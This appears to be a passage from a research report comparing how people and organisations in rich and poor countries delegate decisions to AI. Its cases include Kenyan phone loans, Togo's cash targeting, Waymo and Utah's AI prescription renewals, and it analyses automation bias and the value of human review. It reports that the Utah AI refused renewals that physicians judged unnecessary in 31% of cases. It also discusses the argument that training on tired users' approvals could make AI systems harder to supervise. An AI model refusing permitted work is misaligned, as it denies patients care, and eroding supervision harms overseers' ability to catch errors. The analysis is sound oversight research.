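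This may be because people in poorer countries have more tasks that AI can finish alone, or because they have less experience of where it fails. People with at least 15 years of work experience gave answers about 10 points lower than those in their first year, often because they thought AI lacked the judgement their jobs require. If respondents in poorer countries were younger, age could explain some of the difference between countries. The survey also reached a narrow group, since about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. It recorded what keen users believe about AI and did not measure how often they let it act unsupervised.

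In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used a language model, instead of asking users, to estimate the potential for automating 18,797 work tasks in each of 124 economies. For each task and economy, they used the model to assess whether existing technology could feasibly take over a meaningful part of the labour given local conditions, whether that technology would mainly replace workers or assist them, and whether AI would be central to that technology.

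The share of tasks that technology could automate ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Local conditions mattered most in the poorest countries. In low-income countries, the model classified 43.2% of task and country combinations as automatable under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. This fits the view that scarcity prevents AI adoption.

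But in poorer countries, the tasks that technology could take over were more likely to be ones where it would replace a worker instead of helping one. This resembles the higher automation shares in the Claude data. Much of the technology isn't AI, however. Software that follows fixed rules accounted for more than half of the automatable tasks in low-income countries, compared with about a quarter in high-income ones. AI was central to roughly 35% of automatable tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest. If technology could take over 10% of a poor country's tasks and 50% of a rich country's, AI would be central to about 3.5% of all tasks in the poor country and 35% in the rich one.

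Garg and colleagues compared their estimates with Anthropic's data on Claude use in 95 countries. People used Claude relatively more for the kinds of work that the atlas rated as more automatable in their country. The association was modest for broad kinds of work and very small for individual tasks. The atlas therefore seems to partly reflect where people use AI. Because its categories only concern who does the work, it cannot show whether a business that replaces a clerk with software keeps a supervisor to check its work.

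*The Delegation Divide* (2026) examined whether countries use AI less than their jobs would allow. It rated how much of each country's work people could delegate to AI agents, and found a correlation of 0.86 between these ratings and Claude use across 101 countries. Use in middle-income countries wasn't noticeably below what their jobs would allow. The gap between low-income and high-income countries was smaller in Claude use than in the ratings. The mix of jobs may therefore explain much of why poor countries use Claude so little. However, Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so the two measures may agree partly because both reflect what Claude is good at.

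### Agents may reverse the pattern

Most of the country comparisons are of chat, where a person has to act on the answer before it affects anyone. An agent can change files, run programs and send messages itself. In its June report, Anthropic found that people gave Claude Code, its coding agent, 0.37 points more autonomy on the five-point scale than Claude in its other products, which are mainly for chat. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks. People writing a blog post in chat typically went through 13 rounds of discussion with Claude, while those using Claude Code typically wrote a single prompt.

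If rich countries use more agents, comparing countries on chat alone will understate how much the rich ones delegate. The August 2025 data covered API requests as well as chat, and 77% of the API requests followed an automation pattern, but Appel and colleagues could not sort them by country. Suppose that the API accounts for 30% of AI use in a rich country and 5% in a poor one, and that people automate 45% of chats in the rich country and 55% in the poor one. If 77% of API use is automated in both, automation makes up 54.6% of all use in the rich country and 56.1% in the poor one, and the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 1.5.

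OpenAI's records suggest that people delegate much more to AI through organisational accounts than through individual ones. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that 17.3% of people with organisational accounts had used Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, in the previous 28 days, compared with fewer than 1% of people with individual accounts. Codex produced 63.3% of the text that the organisational users generated with OpenAI's two products. Firms in the World Bank's American survey sample were more than twice as likely to use agents or process automation as those in its six developing countries. The chat data therefore probably miss more delegation in the United States than in Kenya.

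Some lower-income countries use agents heavily, though. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares more than 70 countries and places Vietnam and Pakistan among the top users of agentic tools. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of what the company calls thinking capabilities, measured by how much text its models generate while reasoning before they answer. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, concludes that income alone does not drive the differences between countries. Osborne leads OpenAI's programme of partnerships with governments, and the report promotes that programme.

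Those rankings measure use per active subscriber to the Plus plan, which costs $20 a month. OpenAI warns that this price is a larger share of income in poorer markets, so subscribers there may be unusually intensive users. If 10% of users in the Netherlands subscribed but only 1% in Pakistan, for example, the ranking could be comparing a broader group of Dutch users with only the keenest Pakistani ones. A few exceptions are also enough to support Osborne's claim that income isn't the only influence, even if it is by far the strongest.

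Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a web browser in July 2025 with an assistant that can carry out tasks online. A Harvard researcher worked with the company to analyse hundreds of millions of queries and found that, as expected, users in wealthier and more educated countries were more likely to adopt the agent or use it actively (Euronews, 2025). *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that studies of Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity all link higher use to higher GDP per head. Pakistan can still rank highly on OpenAI's measure, because a country with few agent users can have subscribers who use agents heavily.

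Those subscribers may also be capable of checking an agent's work. The most distinctive requests in Vietnam's Claude conversations were for software development and education, and programmers can test the code an agent writes. Heavy use of agents by Vietnamese programmers would not suggest that Vietnamese clinics or tax offices will let AI decide alone.

Later OpenAI data don't settle whether delegation differs between countries. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) linked company accounts to workers' roles and tasks up to March 2026, but its main findings are about in which firms and jobs people use ChatGPT most.

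### Skilled users let agents do more

Data on individual users give another reason to doubt that delegation indicates a lack of skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated how expert each user seemed at the task. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions by the agent, and an expert's to about 12. Experts therefore delegated more per prompt, and this gap held within every kind of work.

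Users with more expertise also got better results. Among sessions rated novice, 15% ended in a success that Claude could verify, for example through passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher. Expertise ratings depended partly on what users asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected it, so the users who seemed best at supervising the agent also let it do the most between instructions.

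Users in countries where more people use AI delegate less in chat. When people use agents, however, those who know more about the task delegate more. If this second pattern also holds between countries, a shortage of experts could mean less delegation to agents, which would be consistent with the view that scarcity keeps AI simple. But the pattern may not hold between countries, because the data compare individuals and include no measure of national skill.

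Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how the form of supervision changes with experience. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. Newer users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Meanwhile, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one instruction.)

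Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect sign of careful monitoring. In about 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention. Stopping an agent protects people only if its earlier actions can be undone, which is true of most code changes but may not be true of a sent payment.

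The study also examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of these actions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. People seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the involvement figures are upper limits. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see. None of these figures is broken down by country.

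### What a log can show about supervision

The automation share was not designed to measure review, and some of its categories fit that purpose badly. Feedback loops count as automation, even though the user reviews Claude's work and asks for changes. They made up about 10 of the 49 percentage points in the August automation share. In validation, Claude checks the user's work, and this counts as augmentation.

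Chat logs also don't show what people do after the conversation ends. An accountant in Nairobi might ask for a letter to the tax office in one message, then read it carefully and show it to her manager. Someone in Toronto might revise a similar letter with Claude six times and send it without reading the final version. The log would make the second letter look more closely supervised, though only the accountant reviewed the final version.

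Even if users check automated work less often, differences in automation between countries could have only a small effect on the share of AI outputs that a person reviews. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people everywhere check 60% of the results from automated conversations and 90% of those from collaborative ones. Users in a country where 55% of conversations are automated would then check 73.5% of all results, and users in a country where 45% are automated would check 76.5%, a difference of 3 points. That difference would disappear if users in the first country checked just over 65% of their automated results instead of 60%.

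A count of checks alone cannot show whether users could spot a mistake. Anthropic found that the education needed to understand Claude's answers closely followed the education needed to understand users' prompts, with a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries. People therefore tend to get answers they can follow, but someone who can follow an answer about drug doses may still be unable to tell that the dose is wrong.

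For these reasons, the Claude data are weak evidence that people in poorer countries supervise AI less. They show that chat users in low-use countries hand over whole tasks somewhat more often, which is a reason to look for differences in how people check the AI's work. The data come from one company's customers, and the adjusted comparison is more than a year old.

Researchers could now run a better test by comparing how often users in different countries question or correct Claude on the same task. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran their own studies on roughly 250,000 conversations each, without seeing private data. A similar project could make this comparison and also ask those users whether anyone checked the result before acting on it, since Anthropic has already linked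 survey answers to usage records. Researchers could then add each country's management score and number of specialists to see whether scarce skills predict less checking after controlling for income, coursework and account type.

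## Where AI already decides without a person

Usage logs mostly record individuals, who can read an AI's answer before acting on it, but an organisation can remove people from thousands of decisions at once. If organisations do this because they can't find skilled staff, it should be more common in poorer regions. Lenders in Kenya and aid programmes in Togo and Bangladesh have let software choose who gets money. But rich regions are handing over decisions too. Driverless taxis carry passengers in American cities, and Utah is testing AI that renews prescriptions.

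### Loans approved by phone

Digital credit means small, short-term loans that people apply for and receive on a mobile phone. *Digital credit providers, regulatory frameworks, and structural power*, by Upadhyaya, Weitzberg and Bonyo, reports that over six million Kenyans have taken out at least one such loan in the past decade. *Making Digital Credit Truly Responsible* (2019), a study by the consultancy MicroSave, found that 86% of the loans Kenyans took between 2016 and 2018 were digital.

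A borrower applies through a phone menu or an app. The lender's software collects her mobile money transactions and, with some apps, records of where she travels and whom she contacts. A model trained on earlier borrowers uses this data to estimate the chance that she will fail to repay. If the risk is below the lender's cutoff, the software sets a loan limit and sends the money, often within minutes. No loan officer sees the application. The method lets lenders serve people with no credit history, whom a bank would probably have turned away.

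The main reason nobody reviews these loans seems to be their small size. CGAP, a research group on financial services for the poor, analyzed more than 20 million digital loans in Tanzania in *It's Time to Slow Digital Credit's Growth in East Africa* and found that they averaged less than $15. If a lender charges a 10% fee on a $15 loan, it earns $1.50. A loan officer paid $6 an hour would cost $2 for a 20-minute review. Training more loan officers would not change this unless their wages fell a lot. Banks in rich countries approve many credit cards automatically for much the same reason.

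Techweez (2025), a Kenyan technology news site, reported central bank figures showing default rates of 69.4% for loans of 1,000 to 5,000 Kenyan shillings (about $8 to $39) and 16.4% for loans of 50,001 to 100,000 shillings. Techweez attributes the difference to larger borrowers being more responsible, but lenders usually start new customers on small loans and raise the limit for those who repay, so people with larger loans have usually repaid smaller ones already. Some of the defaults on the smallest loans may be losses lenders accept to find out who is reliable, so the high rate doesn't prove that the credit score is useless.

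Surveys of borrowers give lower figures. About 12% of digital borrowers in Kenya and 31% in Tanzania told CGAP that they had defaulted. These are shares of people, not of loans, and some people may not admit to a default. allAfrica's *One in Six Kenyans Default On Loans, Report* describes a more recent household survey, which found that 16.6% of Kenyan borrowers defaulted in 2024, up from 10.7% in 2021. That survey covered every kind of loan, not only digital ones.

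A default can hurt the borrower more than the lender. Kenyan lenders report defaulters to credit reference bureaus, which can shut them out of other loans. By early 2017 the bureaus had blacklisted 2.7 million people, though not all for digital loans, according to FinDev Gateway's *Where Credit Is Due* (2017). A lender can still profit from a group of risky borrowers if enough of them pay the fees, so it has no financial reason to design its software to protect the others from a debt they can't repay. A loan officer might have talked some of them out of borrowing, although one paid per loan would have had little reason to.

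Wrongly refused loans are harder to count than defaults. As with people cleared by screening software, nobody follows up rejected applicants, so nobody knows how many would have repaid.

Regulation came after the industry had grown. CGAP found that in 2017 Kenya's consumer protection rules covered digital loans from banks but not the same product from app-based lenders. Kim and Duvendack (2025) say a key reason borrowers face unnecessary risks is the lack of suitable regulation, and cite reports of illegal debt collection and breaches of privacy. In 2021, Kenya's parliament gave the central bank power to license digital lenders, and licensing rules followed in 2022. Lenders may not blacklist anyone for defaulting on less than 1,000 shillings. According to Techweez, some responded by raising their smallest loan above that amount.

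Weak regulation helped the industry grow. The stronger rules that followed deal mainly with how lenders treat their customers, and lenders still use software instead of loan officers to approve loans.

### Finding poor households without visiting them

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send emergency cash to poor people quickly and without meeting them, but it had no complete register of who was poor. Researchers working with the government built a model that combined satellite images with phone metadata, which record when and where people use their phones but not what they say. The Novissi programme scored every mobile subscriber in the country and sent mobile money to those the model predicted were poorest.

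The World Bank compares this with geographic targeting, which pays people in the poorest areas. Officials don't consider each household under that method either, so the model replaced a cruder rule rather than a caseworker. The World Bank reports a 421% reduction in exclusion errors (poor people the programme misses). This is probably a misprint for 4–21%, since errors can't fall by more than 100%. If geographic targeting missed 500 of every 1,000 poor people, a reduction of 4–21% would still leave 395 to 480 of them without aid.

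In Bangladesh, researchers compared phone data with a better way to identify poor households, a survey of their assets. The government and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money directly to poor people, wanted to reach the poorest 21% of 106,000 households. The researchers visited 5,000 households to measure what they consumed, which showed who was poor, and used the results to train two models. One predicted poverty from more than 1,500 features of how people used their phones. The other was simpler and used the asset survey, which required sending someone to every home.

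The table applies the results to 1,000 households, of which 210 are poor, and assumes that the programme makes 210 grants.

| Method | Poor households that get a grant | Poor households missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 44 | 166 |
| Phone data | 67 | 143 |
| Asset survey | 109 | 101 |

The phone model did only slightly better than random selection. Phone use was a weak predictor of poverty, and the researchers couldn't link 6% of households to any phone records. Only 45% of households thought the method was fair. The asset survey found many more of the poor households but still missed nearly half.

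Phone data are much cheaper than the survey, which leaves more money for grants. With phone targeting, 32% of the grant money reached poor households, compared with 52% with the survey. Even if the phone data were free, the survey would get more money to the poor unless it cost more than about 38% of the budget. The World Bank concludes that phone targeting must become more accurate before programmes can justify using it over other methods, and describes results from Afghanistan as mixed.

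Neither method in Bangladesh had an official review each decision. The asset survey needed far more human work, but that work went into collecting data, and a formula then chose the recipients. The extra work improved the results. Togo and Bangladesh lacked reliable information about incomes, and more experts to check the model would not have provided it.

### What governments in poorer countries buy

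For its 2026 report, the World Bank used an AI model to sort more than 6 million public procurement contracts and identified those for AI used in governments' internal work. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, governments most often bought AI for decision support, mapping from satellite images, and environmental monitoring and early warning. They overwhelmingly bought predictive AI, which estimates something specific such as the chance of a flood, rather than generative AI, which produces text or images.

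Predictive AI often informs a person who then decides what to do. In Mumbai, a forecast of COVID-19 cases helped the city prepare more than 1,200 extra intensive-care beds. In Malaysia, an algorithm plans the routes that rangers walk to deter poachers. Kenya's courts use an algorithm to match more than 10,000 cases a year with over 1,500 mediators, a task too complicated to do well by hand. Court officers make the final decision on every match.

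Kenya's courts kept people involved in decisions, while its phone lenders did not. A national shortage of experts cannot explain this difference, because both hire from the same pool of skilled people. But a court case is worth more of an officer's time than a $15 loan, and a court has to justify its decisions in a way that a lender doesn't.

Decision support can still do harm when officials rely on it too much. Between 2015 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority's automated system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people, many of them from migrant backgrounds. Some lost their jobs, went bankrupt or divorced, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. While the Netherlands is rich and has plenty of trained officials, the World Bank expects such mistakes to last longer in countries with weaker institutions, where people also have fewer ways to contest a decision.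 It thinks that governments tend to deploy AI they can't govern or maintain, and that the problem is worse in lower-income countries.

The contracts also suggest that poorer governments buy much less AI. The World Bank found 338 contracts in 19 low-income countries, about 18 per country, and 11,156 in 40 high-income countries, about 279 per country. Part of the gap may exist because richer governments publish more of their contracts. The count also misses free tools, such as Google's flood forecasts, which are available in 80 countries. A contract for "decision support" may not specify whether an official checks each result or just accepts it. Researchers could read the technical requirements for one common task, such as choosing whom to audit, and compare how often rich and poor governments require an official's approval.

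### Medical drones in Rwanda

Rwanda has used drones from Zipline, an American company, to carry blood to hospitals since 2016. Hospital staff order what they need, and Zipline's workers pack it. The drone then flies itself along a planned route and drops the package by parachute, while staff monitor the flight from the ground. A clinician has already made the medical decision, so the service leaves much less to AI than a phone lender does.

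The service arose mainly from shortages of good roads and of blood stocks at small hospitals. Rwanda also adapted its regulations early. In 2018 it adopted performance-based rules, which require an operator to show that a flight is safe enough for the risks involved, instead of meeting a fixed list of requirements written for ordinary aircraft. An American company could therefore run a national service in Rwanda years before it could do anything similar at home. Rwanda's skilled officials probably helped, because judging an operator's safety case takes more expertise than checking a list.

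### Taxis without drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Software does all the driving in areas the company has approved. Remote staff can give a car guidance in unclear situations, but no passenger or employee checks each turn or lane change before the car makes it.

The evidence on the safety of driverless cars is better than the evidence for any of the systems in poorer countries. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles in four cities with 222 billion miles driven by people in the same places. It counted only crashes that a driver would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than the total of about 200 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 81%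 fewer injury crashes. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's own, more recent analysis gives a similar figure. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that it covers 271 million miles. Other robotaxi companies don't publish how far their cars drive without a person, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. The good results are therefore evidence about Waymo, which chose to publish its mileage, and not about driverless cars in general.

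California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, despite their low crash rate. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that no cars collided. After the ban, the company stopped its freeway rides in every market, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. This was the second halt in California in 2026.

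High wages and a technical lead explain San Francisco's driverless cars much better than a shortage of experts does. The city has plenty of people who can drive, but their wages are high. Suppose that, per car per year, removing the driver saves $100,000 in San Francisco and $8,000 in Nairobi, while the sensors, computers and support cost $30,000 in both cities. A driverless car would then save money only in San Francisco. The companies also needed years of investment, detailed maps and many engineers before they could earn anything.

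### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is the closest example of a rich region turning to AI because experts are scarce. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Patients can ask for another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs and that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. The article also mentions provider shortages and cost barriers among the problems the pilot addresses.

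The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) explains that in phase one of Utah's Doctronic pilot, a physician has to approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In phase two, a clinician reviews it soon after the AI issues the prescription. A patient could then collect the wrong drug before anyone looked, so this would no longer be human review. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot was still in phase one after seven months, and Doctronic planned to check 10% of cases in phase two and a random sample in phase three.

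In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would remain in doubt after the second opinion. If clinicians checked only 10% of renewals in phase two, they would see about two of those 22, after the prescriptions had gone out.

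The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians thought 31% of those refusals were unnecessary. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could adjust the system to approve more. That would save physicians' time, but some of the extra approvals would probably be wrong, so an agreement rate measured before the change wouldn't show how safe the adjusted system is.

The figures come from Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone cannot show that the AI is safe to use without a physician, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. This seems right, because the reviewers judged each case from the information the AI had collected. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, it and the physician could agree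 and both be wrong.

Utah has set a stricter standard for a second company, Legion. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review its AI's first 250 decisions before any prescription goes out and must agree with more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out and must agree with more than 99% before the company can move to monthly random checks. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall short. The two systems may need different standards because they handle different patients, but even a state with plenty of experts has to decide how much agreement is enough.

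The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers found ways someone might deliberately misuse the system, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which the state had not consulted, recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board and, in a presentation titled *Healthcare AI*, asked it to help assess about 40 new proposals.

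The service started in Utah because of the law, though a shortage of doctors may explain why patients want it. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it wouldn't intervene. Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that they chose Utah partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox", and didn't mention looking for the state with the fewest doctors. A sandbox relaxes rules for companies while the state monitors them.

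### Scarcity, wealth or regulation

The table sets the six cases side by side.

| Case | What software decides without a person | What drove it | Main safeguards | Main failure or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone loans in Kenya | Who gets a loan, and how much | Tiny loans that can't pay for an officer; few early rules | Licensing; no blacklisting for the smallest debts | Frequent default, blacklisting, abusive debt collection |
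| Novissi in Togo | Who gets emergency cash | No register of poor people; need for speed | Comparison with other targeting methods | Still misses many poor people |
| Phone targeting in Bangladesh | Which households count as poor | Cost of visiting every home | Test against measured consumption | Missed 68% of poor households |
| Drones in Rwanda | How to fly a planned route | Slow roads; early, flexible rules | Staff order supplies and monitor flights | Dependence on a foreign supplier |
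| Waymo in American cities | All driving in approved areas | High wages; technical lead; state permits | Crash reports; the regulator can withdraw a permit | Cars entered construction closures |
| Prescriptions in Utah | Nothing yet; renewals later | Waived laws; cost and shortage of doctors | A doctor approves every renewal in phase one | Some disputed renewals; no proof of benefit yet |

Regulation best explains where and when these systems started. Doctronic went to a state that would waive its laws, and Zipline went to a country willing to write new ones. App-based lenders grew in Kenya while consumer protection rules didn't cover them, and Waymo took its cars off California's freeways when the state told it to.

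Permissive rules let an organisation automate, but its reason for doing so usually seems to be what a person costs compared with what the decision is worth to it. A loan officer costs too much for a $15 loan, even at Kenyan wages, and a driver costs a lot in San Francisco because wages there are high. Poverty and wealth can therefore both lead to automation, for different kinds of decision. Wealth matters most for expensive technology such as driverless cars, and it probably explains much of the large gap in government contracts.

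A shortage of experts is a weaker explanation than either. It may have contributed in Utah, where doctors still approve every renewal. The governments of Togo and Bangladesh were short of data. Tuberculosis screening is still the strongest example of a shortage of experts leading to unsupervised AI, and it shows that this happens but not that it is common.

Six chosen cases can't show how often organisations in rich and poor regions remove people from decisions. In all but one, software already makes some decision alone, so they leave out organisations that considered this but kept their staff. They also involve tasks as different as lending in Nairobi and changing lanes in Phoenix. The cases can still disprove a sweeping claim, such as that only poor countries let AI act alone. Comparisons within one country are a little more informative, because Kenya's courts and lenders face the same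 national shortage of skills, and Utah differs less from other American states than from Togo.

Cases from rich regions are also easier to find. American companies have to report crashes involving driverless cars, and a driver's video of a Waymo passing the police spread quickly on social media. A Kenyan who is wrongly refused a loan on her phone may not know that software made a mistake. Any list of known cases therefore probably includes too few from places with little oversight.

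## Whether human review prevents harm and what can replace it

Removing a person from a decision makes it more dangerous only if that person would have caught some of the errors. The earlier clinic example assumed that a reviewer catches 80% of them, but studies that measured how many AI errors people notice have often found much lower rates. The fewer errors reviewers catch, the less a district loses by having no reviewers, and the less the shortage of experts matters.

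### Why people miss an AI's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated system that they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

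Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The gap between the two groups was less than 3 percentage points when the AI was right and almost 26 points when it was wrong. A hospital that judged its reviewers by their everyday results might not notice which of them could catch an error. Regions short of experts probably have fewer and weaker reviewers. However, 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a hospital would tolerate from real software, so the exact figures may not apply to real hospitals.

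Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the doctors could see the original recommendations, while the other half could see a version in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

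Doctors with the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, first-choice accuracy on the other three was about 90% with the original recommendations and about 62% with the flawed ones. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

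The result is harder to interpret because the trial had no group without AI. Doctors who got bad advice also lacked the good advice that the others had. A doctor who ignored a wrong recommendation and then failed to find the diagnosis on her own would lower the score as much as one who believed it.

Doctors may also behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without help from a chatbot, and a classifier could tell them apart only slightly better than chance. The researchers took this as evidence that doctors had not simply adopted the AI's assessments. But they had not planted any errors, so the result doesn't show how doctors would have responded to a wrong one.

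### Fatigue and loss of skill

Review may also get worse the longer people do it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An AI agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than its user can read them, and keeps asking for approval. Users get tired and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also do less of the work themselves, so they lose the skill needed to notice a mistake.

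In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when she has to take over. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve confident summaries without checking them, training may favour such summaries and make the next version harder to supervise.

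This position paper reviews existing studies and has no experiment of its own. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine finds documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference is real, but it doesn't show how quickly skills fade, and some of the evidence is programmers' accounts of their own boredom.

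Many of the proposed remedies need spare staff. They include rotating reviewers between tasks, having a second person check important actions, and making experts regularly do the work without AI. A hospital with only one radiologist, for example, can't rotate reviewers. A remedy that takes little extra time is to plant known errors among the AI's real outputs and count how many the reviewer catches. This gives an estimate of *q*, the share of errors caught, which most organisations never measure.

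### What a weak reviewer is worth

The available measurements of *q* are low. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of the errors planted in an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

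The figure most relevant to poorer regions comes from Kenya, where *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated an AI adviser in 16 primary care clinics between July and September 2024. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful advice in 115. The advice appeared in the clinician's final notes in 67 of those cases, so clinicians kept it out of the notes in the other 48, or about 42%.

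That result may reflect more than vigilance. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits, so some of the 48 patients may have been safe only because their clinicians didn't act on any of the AI's advice, good or bad. Some of the 67 clinicians may also have written the same mistake in their notes before the AI suggested it.

Under the earlier rule, review is worth buying if its cost *w* is less than *qpL*, where *q* is the catch rate, *p* the AI's error rate, and *L* the loss from each error. The AI must also still be worth using with review. The table changes only *q* and keeps the other earlier values, including a value of 10 per case and a loss of 100 per error.

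| Share of errors caught | Value of review per case if the AI errs 5% of the time | AI error rates at which review costing 2 is the best choice | AI error rates at which review costing 6 is the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (assumed earlier) | 4.0 | 2.5% to 40% | 7.5% to 20% |
| 44% (teaching videos) | 2.2 | 4.5% to 14.3% | None |
| 42% (Kenyan clinics) | 2.1 | 4.8% to 13.8% | None |
| 33% (patient messages, upper figure) | 1.7 | 6.1% to 11.9% | None |
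| 25% (patient messages, lower figure) | 1.3 | 8.0% to 10.7% | None |

If human review catches 42% of the AI's errors, a clinic that would have to pay 6 for it should never buy it. The clinic should use the AI without review if it errs in fewer than 10% of cases, and should not use it if it errs more often.

This follows from a general limit. Review is most useful for an AI that is only just worth running alone, where expected losses *pL* equal the value of a case, *V*. Review then prevents losses of *qV*, which is the most it can be worth at any error rate. It can therefore be the best choice only if *q* is greater than *w*/*V*. For a case worth 10, a reviewer who costs 6 has to catch more than 60% of errors, and one who costs 2 has to catch more than 20%.

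Reviewers also reject correct answers, which lowers the value of review further. If they reject a share *f* of the AI's correct answers and each rejection costs *F*, review is worth *qpL* − *f*(1 − *p*)*F*. If the AI errs 5% of the time and each rejection costs 10, the rates from *EduPanel* give 2.2 − 0.95 = 1.25, so a reviewer who costs 2 would no longer be worth paying. The experts in that study often recognised bad ratings but rarely changed their own, and an error that someone notices but doesn't correct still does harm.

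A shortage of reviewers therefore does less harm when their review is weak. If the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, losing a reviewer who catches 80% of them lets 40 more errors through, while losing one who catches 42% lets through 21 more. This smaller increase doesn't benefit patients, because the weaker reviewer was already missing 29 errors. Her review can still be well worth having when the stakes are high. If a case is worth 100 and each error causes a loss of 1,000, her review is worth an average of 21 per case.

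### When the AI is better than its reviewer

A human reviewer can make results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone.

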